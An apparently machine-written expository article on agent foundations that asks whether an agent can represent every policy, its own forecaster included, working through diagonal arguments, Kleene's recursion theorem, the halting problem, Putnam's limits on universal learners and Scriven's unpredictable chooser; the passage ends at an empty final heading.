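# Can an agent represent every policy, including its own forecaster?

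## What it means for an agent to represent every policy

Agent foundations is a field between mathematics and philosophy that studies what a system needs in order to form beliefs and choose actions. Much of its theory assumes an agent that considers every way it, or the agents around it, might behave, and chooses by predicting the results. Predicting is itself something the agent does, so the behaviours it considers must include its own predicting. Whether any agent can consider all of these behaviours is a question for computability theory and game theory, and it arises even for very small programs.

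Suppose a program will press one of two buttons, left or right, at noon, and must print a forecast of which one before then. If it presses left whatever happens, the correct forecast is "left" and is easy to find. If the program's last line instead presses whichever button the forecast names, either forecast will come true, and nothing in the set-up favours one over the other. If the last line presses the opposite button, which later sections call a contrarian policy, no forecast the program prints can come true. The three programs can share the same forecasting routine and differ only in what the last line does with the forecast.

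### Policies, forecasters and the evaluation table

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every possible observation. It therefore specifies what the agent would do even in situations it will never meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions, where a history is the full alternating record of the agent's actions and perceptions so far. An "observation" in the first definition can be a whole history of this kind. A forecaster is the part of an agent that predicts what a policy, possibly the agent's own, will do. The policy class is the set of policies that the agent can consider or assign probability to.

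A policy that runs on a computer has a code and a behaviour. The code is the policy's finite description, in practice the text of the program. The behaviour is the function from observations to actions that the code computes. Many codes can share one behaviour. For example, a program that presses left at once behaves the same as one that multiplies two large numbers, discards the answer and then presses left.

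An evaluation table connects codes with behaviours. It is a function E(a, x) that gives what the policy described by a does on observation x, with a row for each description and a column for each observation. An agent may observe other agents, for instance by reading their code before dealing with them. The same list of agents then labels both the rows and the columns. Here is such a table for three agents, each of which observes one agent (possibly a copy of itself) and presses a button.

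| | observes agent 1 | observes agent 2 | observes agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | left | left | left |
| agent 2 | right | left | right |
| agent 3 | left | right | left |

Agent 1 has the code "press left". Agent 2 has the code "press left on observing agent 2, otherwise press right". Agent 3 contains a forecaster. Its code is "work out which button the observed agent would press on observing agent 1, and press that one", or in symbols E(3, x) = E(x, 1). When agent 3 observes agent 2, it works out that E(2, 1) = right and presses right. When it observes itself, it needs E(3, 1), and the same rule gives E(3, 1) = E(1, 1) = left, so it presses left. The calculation stops there and agent 3 has correctly forecast part of its own behaviour, so self-prediction alone does not create a paradox.

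The code "press right on observing agent 2, otherwise press left" produces the same row as agent 3's code but contains no forecaster. Whether an agent forecasts therefore depends on its code and can't be determined from its row.

An evaluation table is complete for a policy class if every policy in the class appears as a row. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, calls this property "row-surjective" and defines it to mean that for every policy h there is a description a such that, for all x, E(a, x) = h(x). The order of the quantifiers matters because one description has to work for all observations. In the three-agent table, agent 2 agrees with the policy "always press right" on observing agents 1 and 3, and agent 3 agrees with it on observing agent 2. Some row therefore matches the policy for each observation, but no row presses right for all three. The table is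 complete for the class made up of its own three rows, but incomplete for any class that includes "always press right". A policy can have more than one description in a complete table, and in Higuchi's smallest example two descriptions stand for the same function.

The older literature calls a function "representable" if it appears as a row. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, put the description first in their definition, as here, and remark that if predicates talk about a set, representable predicates let the set talk about itself. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, puts the description second, but the definitions otherwise agree.

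### Three senses of "represent"

Saying that an agent can represent a policy may mean that it can name the policy by its code, that it can work out what the policy does and so fill in the policy's row, or that it gives the policy positive prior probability, which later evidence can raise. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others.

An agent can easily name something without being able to work out what follows from it. In one example in *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write a program for an agent and a program for its world, and let each refer to the other by quining, the technique by which a program reconstructs its own text. They also allow that an agent much smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but still be able to infer only very roughly what follows. They call doubt about the consequences of one's own beliefs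 logical uncertainty.

Working out a row can fail even when the code is short. Suppose agent 3's code is changed to "press whatever the observed agent presses on observing itself", or E(3, x) = E(x, x). It still reaches an answer when it observes agent 1 or agent 2. When it observes itself, the rule gives only E(3, 3) = E(3, 3), which both buttons satisfy. If it tries to find an answer by running the observed agent's code, it starts a copy of itself, which starts another, and no copy ever presses a button. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same endless loop for two agents that simulate each other.

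Standard Bayesian theory does not account for the gap between naming a policy and working out what it does. A probability distribution assigns probability one to every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know its own action. The idealisation gives the agent this knowledge automatically, but an actual program has to compute it.

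A different requirement is that a Bayesian forecaster's prior give some weight to the policies actually in play. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth. The forecaster keeps a list of candidate policies with a weight on each. After every action it sees, it multiplies each weight by the probability that candidate gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are the three agents of the table, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a stranger observes agent 2 and presses right. Only agent 3 would have done so, so its weight rises to 1. The stranger then observes agent 1 and presses right again, which agent 3 would never do. Every weight is now zero, and the rescaling step divides by zero. The stranger's policy was "always press right", which was not on the list. If the forecaster had given that policy a prior weight of one in a million,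 the same two presses would have raised its weight to 1.

An agent may be able to name a policy and still give it no weight. The best-known case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment by the length of the programs that produce it and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can be defined in one line, but it is harder to compute than any environment among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat its interaction history as the product of a process outside those hypotheses. Conversely, giving a policy weight is of little use if the agent cannot calculate the policy's probabilities. A hypothesis gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to what happened, so an agent that cannot calculate that probability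 does not know how much to adjust the weight.

The impossibility results in later sections limit different abilities in this group. Counting arguments compare the number of behaviours with the number of descriptions, so they limit what an agent can name. Results about computation mostly limit what it can work out. Higuchi, for example, distinguishes listing programs from evaluating them. One can list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs, but no program that always answers can evaluate a list containing every yes-or-no function computed by programs that always answer. The game-theoretic results concern prior probability. A proof that no agent can work out every row therefore leaves open whether some agent can name every row.

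### Why the forecaster is part of what it forecasts

An agent that acts on its forecasts cannot leave itself out of the calculation when it predicts its own behaviour, as an astronomer can when she predicts an eclipse. The agent's action is r(f), where f is the forecast and r is its rule for responding to forecasts, and its policy consists of the forecaster and the rule together. Filling in the agent's row therefore requires working out f. A change in the forecaster can also change the row. If agent 3's forecaster mistakenly returned "left" for agent 2, agent 3 would press left on every observation and behave exactly like agent 1.

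Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and route the road to make it wrong. Surveying more carefully does not help, because whatever map the surveyor draws, the builders will choose a route that differs from it.

An agent may have to forecast its own forecaster even if it only sets out to predict others. Meulemans and colleagues start from agents that try to predict each other. A neighbour's action depends on what it expects the agent to do, so the agent has to model the neighbour's forecaster, which is in turn modelling an agent that acts on its own forecasts.

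Classical theory avoids the issue by placing the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. AIXI is the formal version of Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist, meaning that its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

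Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent, meaning that she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as large as Emmy herself, so they write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Taken strictly, this applies to a detailed working model. Emmy could still store her own code, which may be short, and their example of an agent that knows the true physics shows how much a compact description can cover.

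Meulemans and colleagues define both kinds of agent by their beliefs. A decoupled agent, which sits outside its environment, holds beliefs about functions that take a history and an action and return probabilities for the next percept. These functions do not predict the agent's own action. An embedded agent holds beliefs about "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to percepts and to the agent's own actions together. The part of those beliefs that predicts the agent's next action is its self-model. Because one set of beliefs covers both percepts and actions, the agent can treat its own action as evidence about how similar agents will act.

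Under these definitions, an agent can predict its own actions without being embedded. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions. But it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, and Meulemans and colleagues count it as decoupled.

### The question in exact form

Which policy classes have a complete table that a policy in the class can evaluate? A table is complete if every policy in the class has a row. A policy can evaluate the table if it outputs E(a, x) when it observes a description a together with an observation x.

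If the agent did not have to evaluate policies from inside, the question would be about an outside observer with unlimited resources, which theories of ideal reasoning often rely on. In the discussion under *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's work, one commenter objects to this reliance using set notation. Let S be the strategies that agents can actually carry out, and let R be the rule "search all of S and follow the best". R is usually not in S. For instance, Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all computable hypotheses, but that average is not itself computable. Another reader replied that searching chess exhaustively is equally impossible, yet programs that search a few moves ahead and then estimate still play decent chess. This is a fair defence of R as a guide to design, but it doesn't show that agents can carry out R.

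A class of policies can have a complete table even if no policy in the class evaluates that table. Suppose the class contains only "always press left" and "always press right", so a table with two rows is complete. A policy that evaluates this table must press left when it observes the description of "always press left" and right when it observes the other description. Neither policy in the class does this, because neither responds to what it observes. Adding the evaluator to the class is not enough, because the table then needs a new row, which the evaluator must also handle.

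A class that contains only "always press left" passes both tests, because pressing left is the correct evaluation of every policy in it. But an agent confined to that class has no alternatives to consider. How much larger a class can be and still pass depends on which other policies it must include alongside the evaluator, especially whether it must include the policy that runs the evaluator and presses the opposite button.

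## The counting argument and the diagonal argument

### Counting policies

Suppose there are three agents, and each observes one of the three and then presses left or right. A policy assigns one of the two buttons to each agent that might be observed, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Three agents can carry out at most three of them, which leaves at least five that no agent carries out. With n agents there are 2^n policies, so ten agents can carry out at most 10 of 1,024. Adding agents makes the shortage worse, because each new agent carries out at most one more policy but doubles the number of possible policies.

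There is no shortage if the agents have only one button, since "press it" is then the only policy. The shortage can also disappear if policies cannot depend on exactly which agent is involved. Suppose each of eight agents carries a red, green or blue label, and policies depend only on the colour. With two buttons, there are again 2^3 = 8 policies, so eight agents are enough to carry out all of them.

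Infinite sets need more care, because an infinite set can have as many members as one of its own parts. For example, pairing each whole number n with 2n matches every whole number with an even number and uses every even number. Georg Cantor therefore compared infinite sets by trying to match their members one to one. He proved that no matching of a set's members with its subsets covers all the subsets. A policy that presses the left or right button after observing an agent corresponds to a subset of the agents, the ones for which it presses right. So there are always more such policies than agents, even if there are infinitely many agents.

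Cantor's proof, which Yanofsky reproduces in translation, already contains an evaluation table. Cantor considered every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each number from 0 to 1. He supposed that a single two-place function φ(x, z) yields all of these functions, one for each value of z, and then described a function that it does not yield. This method, now called the diagonal argument, let him prove that an infinite set has more such functions than elements. For a finite set of n elements, counting is enough, because there are 2^n functions and 2^n is larger than n.

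Counting is of little use once the policy class is smaller than the set of all functions. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be listed by length, and alphabetically within each length. Every computable policy has at least one program, so there are no more computable policies than programs. As far as counting goes, then, an agent that can name every program can name every computable policy. Counting does show that most policies have no program. Yanofsky notes, for example, that there are only countably many Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), so they can be listed, whereas no list contains every set of words.

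Similarly, counting does not rule out a table with a row for every continuous policy. Suppose each point of the interval [0, 1] labels an agent, and the action is also a number from 0 to 1, such as the setting of a dimmer switch. By Cantor's theorem, there are more functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] than there are points. But a continuous policy is determined by its values at the fractions, because there are fractions as close as one likes to any point. One can list the fractions, so a continuous policy amounts to a list of numbers, each with an infinite string of digits. One can then merge the list into a single string by writing the strings one under another and reading the digits along the slanting lines (the first digit of the first string, then the second digit of the first and the first of the second, and so on). There are therefore no more continuous policies than points.

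### Finding the missing row

When the counting argument proves that policies are missing, it doesn't identify any of them, but the diagonal argument identifies at least one. The table below shows the three agents from the previous section again, with each agent's response to itself in bold.

| | observes agent 1 | observes agent 2 | observes agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | **left** | left | left |
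| agent 2 | right | **left** | right |
| agent 3 | left | right | **left** |
| missing policy | right | right | right |

The last line reverses each entry on the diagonal. It differs from agent 1's row in the first column, from agent 2's row in the second and from agent 3's row in the third, so it cannot be any of the three rows. Here it happens to be "always press right", the policy found in the previous section by comparing rows one at a time. For any table of this kind, the diagonal method finds a missing policy without a search.

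Adding a fourth agent to carry out the missing policy leaves another policy missing. The table then needs a fourth column, for observing agent 4. The other agents' codes determine that agent 1 presses left in this case, while agents 2 and 3 press right. The diagonal of the larger table is left, left, left, right. Swapping left and right along it gives "press left on observing agent 4, otherwise press right", and no agent does that. Higuchi observes that enlarging the table cannot fix this, because each new row adds its own diagonal entry.

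Yanofsky proves that the trouble does not come from letting agents observe themselves. Reversing at least one entry in every row, in different columns, is enough to produce a missing policy, and none of these entries has to lie on the diagonal. In the three-agent table, take agent 2's response to agent 1 (right), agent 3's response to agent 2 (right) and agent 1's response to agent 3 (left). Reversing them gives the policy left, left, right, which is also missing, although none of the three entries is an agent's response to itself. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in diagonal arguments and leaves the question open. For tables, the diagonal seems to be mainly a convenient way to ensure that the new policy differs from every row.

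### Lawvere's theorem

*Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006; first published in 1969) traces Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox about sets that do not contain themselves, and Gödel's and Tarski's theorems on proof and truth to one result about fixed points. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function sends to itself. The result can be stated for an evaluation table E whose rows and columns have the same labels. If every function from labels to actions appears as a row of E, then every function g from actions to actions has a fixed point.

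The proof takes three steps.

1. Choose any g, and define a policy h by h(x) = g(E(x, x)). In words, h looks up what x does on observing x and applies g to it.
2. Every function from labels to actions is a row, so h is a row. Let a be its description. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Put x = a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so g sends the action E(a, a) to itself.

If g swaps left and right, it has no fixed point, so no table for two buttons can contain every policy, and Cantor's theorem follows. The same holds for any larger set of actions, because a function that sends one action b to a different action c, and every other action to b, also has no fixed point. Higuchi concludes that a table containing every function exists only if there is exactly one action and at least one agent.

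That seems to leave the theorem with no interesting positive use, and Bauer remarks in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability* that it is not easy to find one. He finds his examples by replacing ordinary sets with a setting in which all functions are computable. Lawvere stated the theorem generally enough to allow this. We first choose which functions are permitted, such as the continuous or computable ones, and then require E, g and every row to be permitted. The three steps still work because combining permitted functions gives another permitted function. But the theorem now guarantees fixed points only for permitted maps g, and a complete table may exist if all of these have fixed points.

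The diagonal argument does not rule out a continuous complete table for dimmer settings, because every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point (a case of Brouwer's theorem). It does rule one out for compass headings, because turning by 90 degrees is continuous and changes every heading. *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises*, a problem set for students of agent foundations, includes an exercise to show that no space of agents has a continuous complete table for policies whose actions are headings. Counting would not have revealed this difference between dimmers and compasses, since there are no more continuous policies from [0, 1] to headings than there are points in [0, 1].

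One reader of the exercises proposed a counterexample in which each agent is labeled with a real number, and agent x, on observing agent y, takes the heading x + y radians. This table is continuous, and every heading occurs in every row. Another reader replied that a table can contain every action without containing every policy. For example, suppose there are two agents, and each presses left on observing itself and right on observing the other. Both buttons occur in every row and column, but no row is "always press left" or "always press right".

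The theorem also concerns only exact representation. If the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, we can list every policy that presses right on observing only finitely many of them. For any policy and any finite set of observations, some policy on this list agrees with it on the whole set. An agent that will face at most a thousand situations, and knows which, therefore loses nothing by using the list. But the list omits "always press right", and the diagonal argument affects an agent that needs a single description to be right about every observation. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematical encyclopedia nLab, gives the corresponding example for compass headings, in which a list of policies comes arbitrarily close to every policy although no list contains them all.

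### The contrarian policy

The argument becomes a limit on forecasting when the table is itself a program. Suppose that E is a total program, so it answers "left" or "right" for every description a and observation x, and that every policy computed by a total program appears as a row. Let h(x) be the button that E(x, x) does not name. A total program can compute h by running E(x, x), which always finishes, and swapping the answer, so h must be some row k. But then E(k, k) = h(k), which contradicts the definition of h. Higuchi concludes that no total computable table contains every total computable policy.

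This does not conflict with the count of programs. A complete table for these policies exists as a mathematical object, with one row for each program that halts on every observation. The theorem shows only that no total program can compute the table's entries. Reversing the table's diagonal gives a policy that no program carries out, so the table is complete without a row for it.

The policy h is the contrarian policy for the forecaster E. A contrarian policy consults the forecast of its own action and does something else. When h observes another agent x, it works out which button x presses on observing itself and presses the other one, which does not affect the accuracy of the forecast about x. When h observes its own description k, the forecast is about h's own press, so pressing the other button makes the forecast false.

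The contrarian is also easy to build. It consists of the forecaster and one instruction that swaps the answer, so an agent that can run E and press either button can carry out h. But h is contrarian only towards E. A different program can forecast h correctly on every observation, just as the fourth agent's row matched the policy missing from the three-agent table, and that program has a contrarian of its own. So every total forecaster of this kind fails on some policy, but the argument does not show that they all fail on the same one.

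Suppose the forecaster may also answer "no forecast". The contrarian can press right if the forecast is "left", and press left if the forecast is "right" or "no forecast". None of the three answers is a fixed point of that response, so the table still has no row for the contrarian. Yanofsky gives a linguistic version in which someone tries to escape the liar paradox by classing some sentences as meaningless, but the paradox returns with "This sentence is false or meaningless". The forecaster can answer "no forecast" about the contrarian and still be right whenever it names a button, but its table is then incomplete.

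### Programs that know their own code

The contradiction may seem to depend on a program that contains its own description, which looks impossible because a text can't contain a full copy of itself and anything else. Yanofsky describes a similar worry about John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, whose designer seems to need the finished description before starting work.

A program can get round this by quining, which means storing part of its text and using that part twice. For example, anyone who follows the instruction below will write out the instruction itself. Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Higuchi gives a short Python program that works the same way. It stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, then prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap, without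 ever opening its own source file. *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* also covers a program that applies any chosen function to its own source, for instance by printing the source backwards. Since a forecaster is a function, a program can apply it to its own source in the same way.

The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any total program that turns codes into codes, such as an automatic editor that changes a line in every program it receives. Then some code e behaves the same as f(e). Higuchi's proof again runs programs on their own codes.

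1. For any code x, write a program q(x) that does the following on input z. It first runs program x on the code x. If this ends with an output v, it treats v as a code and runs program v on z. Writing q(x) only requires inserting x into a fixed text, so q is total even if the program it writes runs forever.
2. The procedure "apply q, then apply f" is also a total program. Let b be its code, so that running b on x gives f(q(x)).
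3. Let e = q(b). By the first step, e runs b on b, obtains f(q(b)), which is f(e), and runs that program on z. So e and f(e) do the same thing on every z.

The theorem shows that for some code e, the programs with codes e and f(e) behave identically, even though the codes can differ. For example, if f adds 1 to every code, f(e) never equals e, but some program still behaves exactly like the next one on the list. If f maps each code e to the code of a program that prints e, then some program prints its own code.

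Kleene's theorem also yields the contrarian program of the opening example. For any total forecaster E, let f map e to the program "on observing x, compute E(e, x) and press the other button". The theorem gives a program e that behaves the same way as f(e), so E is wrong about e on every observation. The contrarian h in the table was guaranteed to defeat the forecast only when it observed its own description. A program built with Kleene's theorem doesn't need to observe its description, because it can reconstruct it.

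Let f turn e into "compute E(e, x) and press the predicted button". The resulting program has the same access to its own code and the same forecaster as the contrarian, yet E correctly predicts its action on every observation. Access to its own code therefore does not prevent a program from predicting itself correctly. Whether the forecast is correct depends on how the program responds to it.

### The universal machine

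No total program can evaluate all total programs, but a program that may run forever can evaluate all programs. Alan Turing described such a universal machine in 1936, and every computer that runs a language interpreter contains a version of it. The universal machine U takes a code e and an input x and runs program e on x one instruction at a time. If e stops with an answer, U gives the same answer. If e runs forever, so does U, and the entry U(e, x) in its table stays blank. The table has a row for every computable partial policy, meaning one that may give no answer on some observations.

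Since U is a program, it has a row in its own table, and so does its contrarian. Let k be the code of the contrarian, which computes U(x, x) and presses the other button. Like the self-simulating version of agent 3 in the previous section, the contrarian starts endless copies of itself when it observes k, because it calls U on its own code, and it never presses a button. The equation U(k, k) = swap(U(k, k)) still holds because both sides are blank.

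The swap now has, in effect, a fixed point, which is the absence of an answer. Kleene's theorem gives the same result. If f turns e into "run e on x and press the other button", some program must behave like its own opposite, and only a program that never presses anything can do that. A blank entry differs from the answer "no forecast" in the example above, because a program can react to an answer, but there is no point at which it can react to a calculation that never ends.

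Blank entries would matter less to an agent that has to press a button by noon if it could recognise them in advance, because it could run U where U would return an answer and use a default elsewhere. No total program can recognise every blank entry. Suppose that H(e, x) always answers whether program e stops on input x. We could then write a program that, given n, computes H(n, n), stops if the answer is "runs forever", and loops forever if the answer is "stops". Given its own code p, this program does the opposite of the answer H(p, p), so H is wrong. This result is called the undecidability of the halting problem.

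A solution posted under *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* derives the same limit from the result about tables. Given H, one could fill in the table by computing H(e, x) for each e and x to learn whether program e stops on x. If it does, one runs it and enters its answer. Otherwise, one enters "left". Every entry would be computable in finite time, and a program that always answers would keep its row unchanged. The table would therefore be total, computable and complete for total computable policies, which the contrarian policy has already shown to be impossible. Stopping each calculation after a fixed number of steps produces a total table, but some of its entries are wrong.

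The agent cannot reliably recognise even very simple behaviour from code. Suppose a total program D could decide which programs always press left. Using D, we could compute a function f that sends every program that always presses left to one fixed program that does not, and every other program to one fixed program that does. By Kleene's theorem, some program n behaves like f(n). But f(n) always presses left exactly when n does not, so D cannot exist. Yanofsky gives this argument for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, a result known as Rice's theorem. Answering on every observation is one such property, so no program can sort the total programs out of the full list.

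These limits concern a single procedure that has to work for every program. It can still be easy to prove what a particular program does, such as that a one-line program always presses left. Higuchi points out that the limits also do not apply to properties of a program's text. A program can check whether another program's source contains a given character just by reading the source.

### The premises of the diagonal argument

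Suppose that a forecaster E evaluates a complete table for some policy class. The argument derives a contradiction from four premises.

1. The evaluator always answers: E(a, x) is an action for every description a and observation x.
2. Some permitted map g on the action values has no fixed point.
3. The class contains the contrarian of each of its members: if a policy F is in the class, so is the policy that responds to x with g(F(x, x)).
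4. The forecaster belongs to the class it forecasts.

E is in the class by the fourth premise, and its contrarian is in the class by the third. The table is complete, so the contrarian has some description a, which gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)). E(a, a) is an action by the first premise, so it is a fixed point of g, which contradicts the second premise. The class need not contain every function, or even every computable one. Higuchi and Yanofsky both note that the proof uses only the one row it constructs.

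The contradiction needs all four premises, and the universal machine avoids it by violating only the first. The machine and its contrarian are both partial computable policies, and swapping left and right still leaves neither button fixed. The drawback is that an agent relying on the machine may wait forever for an answer, with no general way to tell whether one will come.

A machine with one button violates only the second premise, but the agent has nothing to choose. More useful cases have many action values and a restricted set of maps between them. If the forecast is a probability of pressing left, and the agent's actual probability varies continuously with the forecast, then by Brouwer's theorem at least one forecast equals the actual probability. This answers the diagonal objection but does not supply a complete table. Whether any space of agents can carry out all of its own continuous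 policies is a separate question.

The previous section's class, which contains only the policy "always press left", violates the third premise because the contrarian, "always press right", is outside the class. A larger class might also lack contrarians if its members cannot reverse an answer or cannot use one observation twice. The contrarian needs its observation x both as the description of a policy and as what that policy observes, and Higuchi stresses that the diagonal proof requires this duplication.

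Finally, bounded-loop programs fix the number of repetitions of every loop before that loop begins, so they always stop. An ordinary program can evaluate all of them by following their instructions. This evaluator also always stops, so a total program can compute the complete table for the class. The contrarian of any bounded-loop program is also a bounded-loop program, because constructing it only requires copying the input and swapping the output. The evaluator therefore cannot be a bounded-loop program, and only a program outside the class can forecast all of it.

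## Forecasting something that reacts to the forecast

### Learning a pattern from the past

The evaluator in the diagonal argument receives a description of the policy it has to forecast, but forecasters often have less information. Suppose an agent presses left or right once a day. Each morning, a forecaster that has seen only the earlier presses gives a probability that today's press will be left. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable forecaster can learn every computable pattern of presses.

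*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) gives a short version of the proof. The agent runs the forecaster on its own past presses, then presses left if the forecaster gives left a probability below 1/2 and right otherwise. The forecaster is computable, so the sequence of presses is computable too. Yet the forecaster never gives the actual press a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

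Laplace's rule, for example, gives left a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k left presses in n days. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the agent presses right. The forecast falls to 1/3, so the agent presses left, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The agent keeps alternating between right and left forever, and the forecasts for left run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Laplace's rule never does better than a coin toss on this agent, although a two-line program could forecast it perfectly.

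Putnam aimed his proof at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to define by formula how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He read the programme as a design for a universal learning machine, which would have to be computable and eventually pick up every computable pattern. The proof shows that no formula meets both conditions. Putnam thought a different method could meet them by taking hypotheses in the order scientists propose them and predicting with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method settles on it.

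Sterkenburg, following an earlier analysis by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, finds this comparison unfair. Putnam's method needs a supply of hypotheses from outside. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so any computable supply leaves out some pattern that the method will never learn. Likewise, a Bayesian forecaster learns any true hypothesis on its list, but no computable list is complete. Putnam's proof therefore applies to every method of learning from past data, including his own.

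One might instead relax the requirement that the forecaster be computable. Partial programs escape the diagonal argument because their tables can have blank entries, and Solomonoff induction, in the form Leonid Levin made rigorous, relies on a similar relaxation. It gives every finite sequence of presses a weight that a program can approximate from below, so the estimates only rise towards the correct value. One such weighting is universal, meaning that it never falls below some fixed fraction of any other. But the forecast for left is the weight of the record followed by left, divided by the weight of the record alone. Raising the estimate of the second weight lowers the ratio, so estimates of the forecast can move both up and down.

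*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. If one could, an agent could search for a run of lefts after which the forecast for another left exceeds 1/2, press left that many times, press right once, and start again. The search would always succeed, because the forecaster learns every computable pattern, including "left from now on". But the agent's presses would then form a computable pattern that the forecaster gets wrong infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach the right value, but without indicating when they are close.

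This is little help to a forecaster that has to answer by a deadline. It must stop improving its guess at some point, and if it picks that point by a computable rule, it is a computable forecaster again and Putnam's agent can defeat it. No limit-computable forecaster is universal either, because the original argument also applies to them if the agent has an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg notes that the same holds at every higher level of computability in the standard hierarchy.

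### How complex a forecaster has to be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks how simple a sequence can be and still defeat a given forecaster. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. His forecasters name a single button each time, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it. The contrarian program that defeats a forecaster is only a constant longer than the forecaster, so every forecaster fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. A forecaster that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant.

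A forecaster can still be much simpler than some of the sequences it learns. A program that always answers "left" learns any sequence that is all lefts from some point on, however complicated its beginning. But a program has to be longer to learn all the sequences up to a given complexity.

Legg shows that this lower bound is nearly exact by building a forecaster of length n plus a term of the order of log n. The forecaster stores h, the number of programs of length n or less that produce presses forever. To forecast the press that follows a record of k presses, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 presses. It then picks one whose first k presses match the record and predicts that program's next press. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs produce k + 1 presses, and any two of them that produce different sequences differ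 within their first k presses, so the forecast is correct. Storing h takes up almost all of the forecaster's length. No single program can compute h from n, since the forecaster could then be far shorter than the lower bound allows.

Legg also proves that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians cannot identify these forecasters by proof. Suppose a consistent formal system could prove, for some large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search the system's proofs until it found this one, then print the forecaster. The search program must contain n, which takes only about log n digits, so the forecaster's complexity would be about log n, contradicting the bound, which requires at least n. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems this limit applies from an n of around 1,000.

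### Working out a secret forecast

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a human version of the contrarian policy, a chooser who wants above all to falsify whatever a predictor concludes about her. If the predictor announces a forecast, she does something else. Scriven argues that keeping the forecast secret does not help if the chooser knows what information the predictor has and can work out whatever follows from it before she must choose. If the information implies that she will press left, she works this out and presses right. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast.

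The predictor may still guess correctly, but Scriven claims only that the predictor can have no grounds for confidence in the guess. A third person watching both might predict the chooser, if the chooser isn't also trying to defy that person or doesn't know what that person knows. Scriven adds that a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors at once, so with two buttons she cannot defy two predictors who disagree.

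Scriven uses an experiment on himself to argue that she could defy the prediction even if the predictor knew everything about her. A predictor guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has one chance in two of matching the omniscient forecast. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, and Scriven has defied all ten guesses. He concludes that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle, although one can still explain the choice afterwards. He adds that it is easy to program a computer to behave this way.

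Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), reply that the argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate, and the chooser has to duplicate the predictor's calculation, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each can finish only with more computing steps than the other has. Then they can't both finish. If the predictor has a million steps and the chooser a thousand, the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the forecast, and it comes true. If the numbers are swapped, the predictor has to guess.

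Scriven's argument needs both the predictor and the chooser to finish. If the predictor runs out of time, that shows only that this particular predictor was too slow, and if the chooser runs out of time, she has no prediction to defy. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser it cannot predict, but they deny that there could be a single chooser whom no predictor can predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't settle the matter in Scriven's favour, because if the predictor has unlimited time too, neither may ever stop. The universal machine may also never stop when it runs its own contrarian.

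Their reply works only if the predictor has to simulate the chooser. Putnam's forecaster uses the record of past presses, so the time it takes does not depend on what the agent is calculating, and an agent with enough time can always copy it. The reply also fails once the predictor announces the forecast, because the chooser then has nothing to work out.

### Forecasts that stay true when announced

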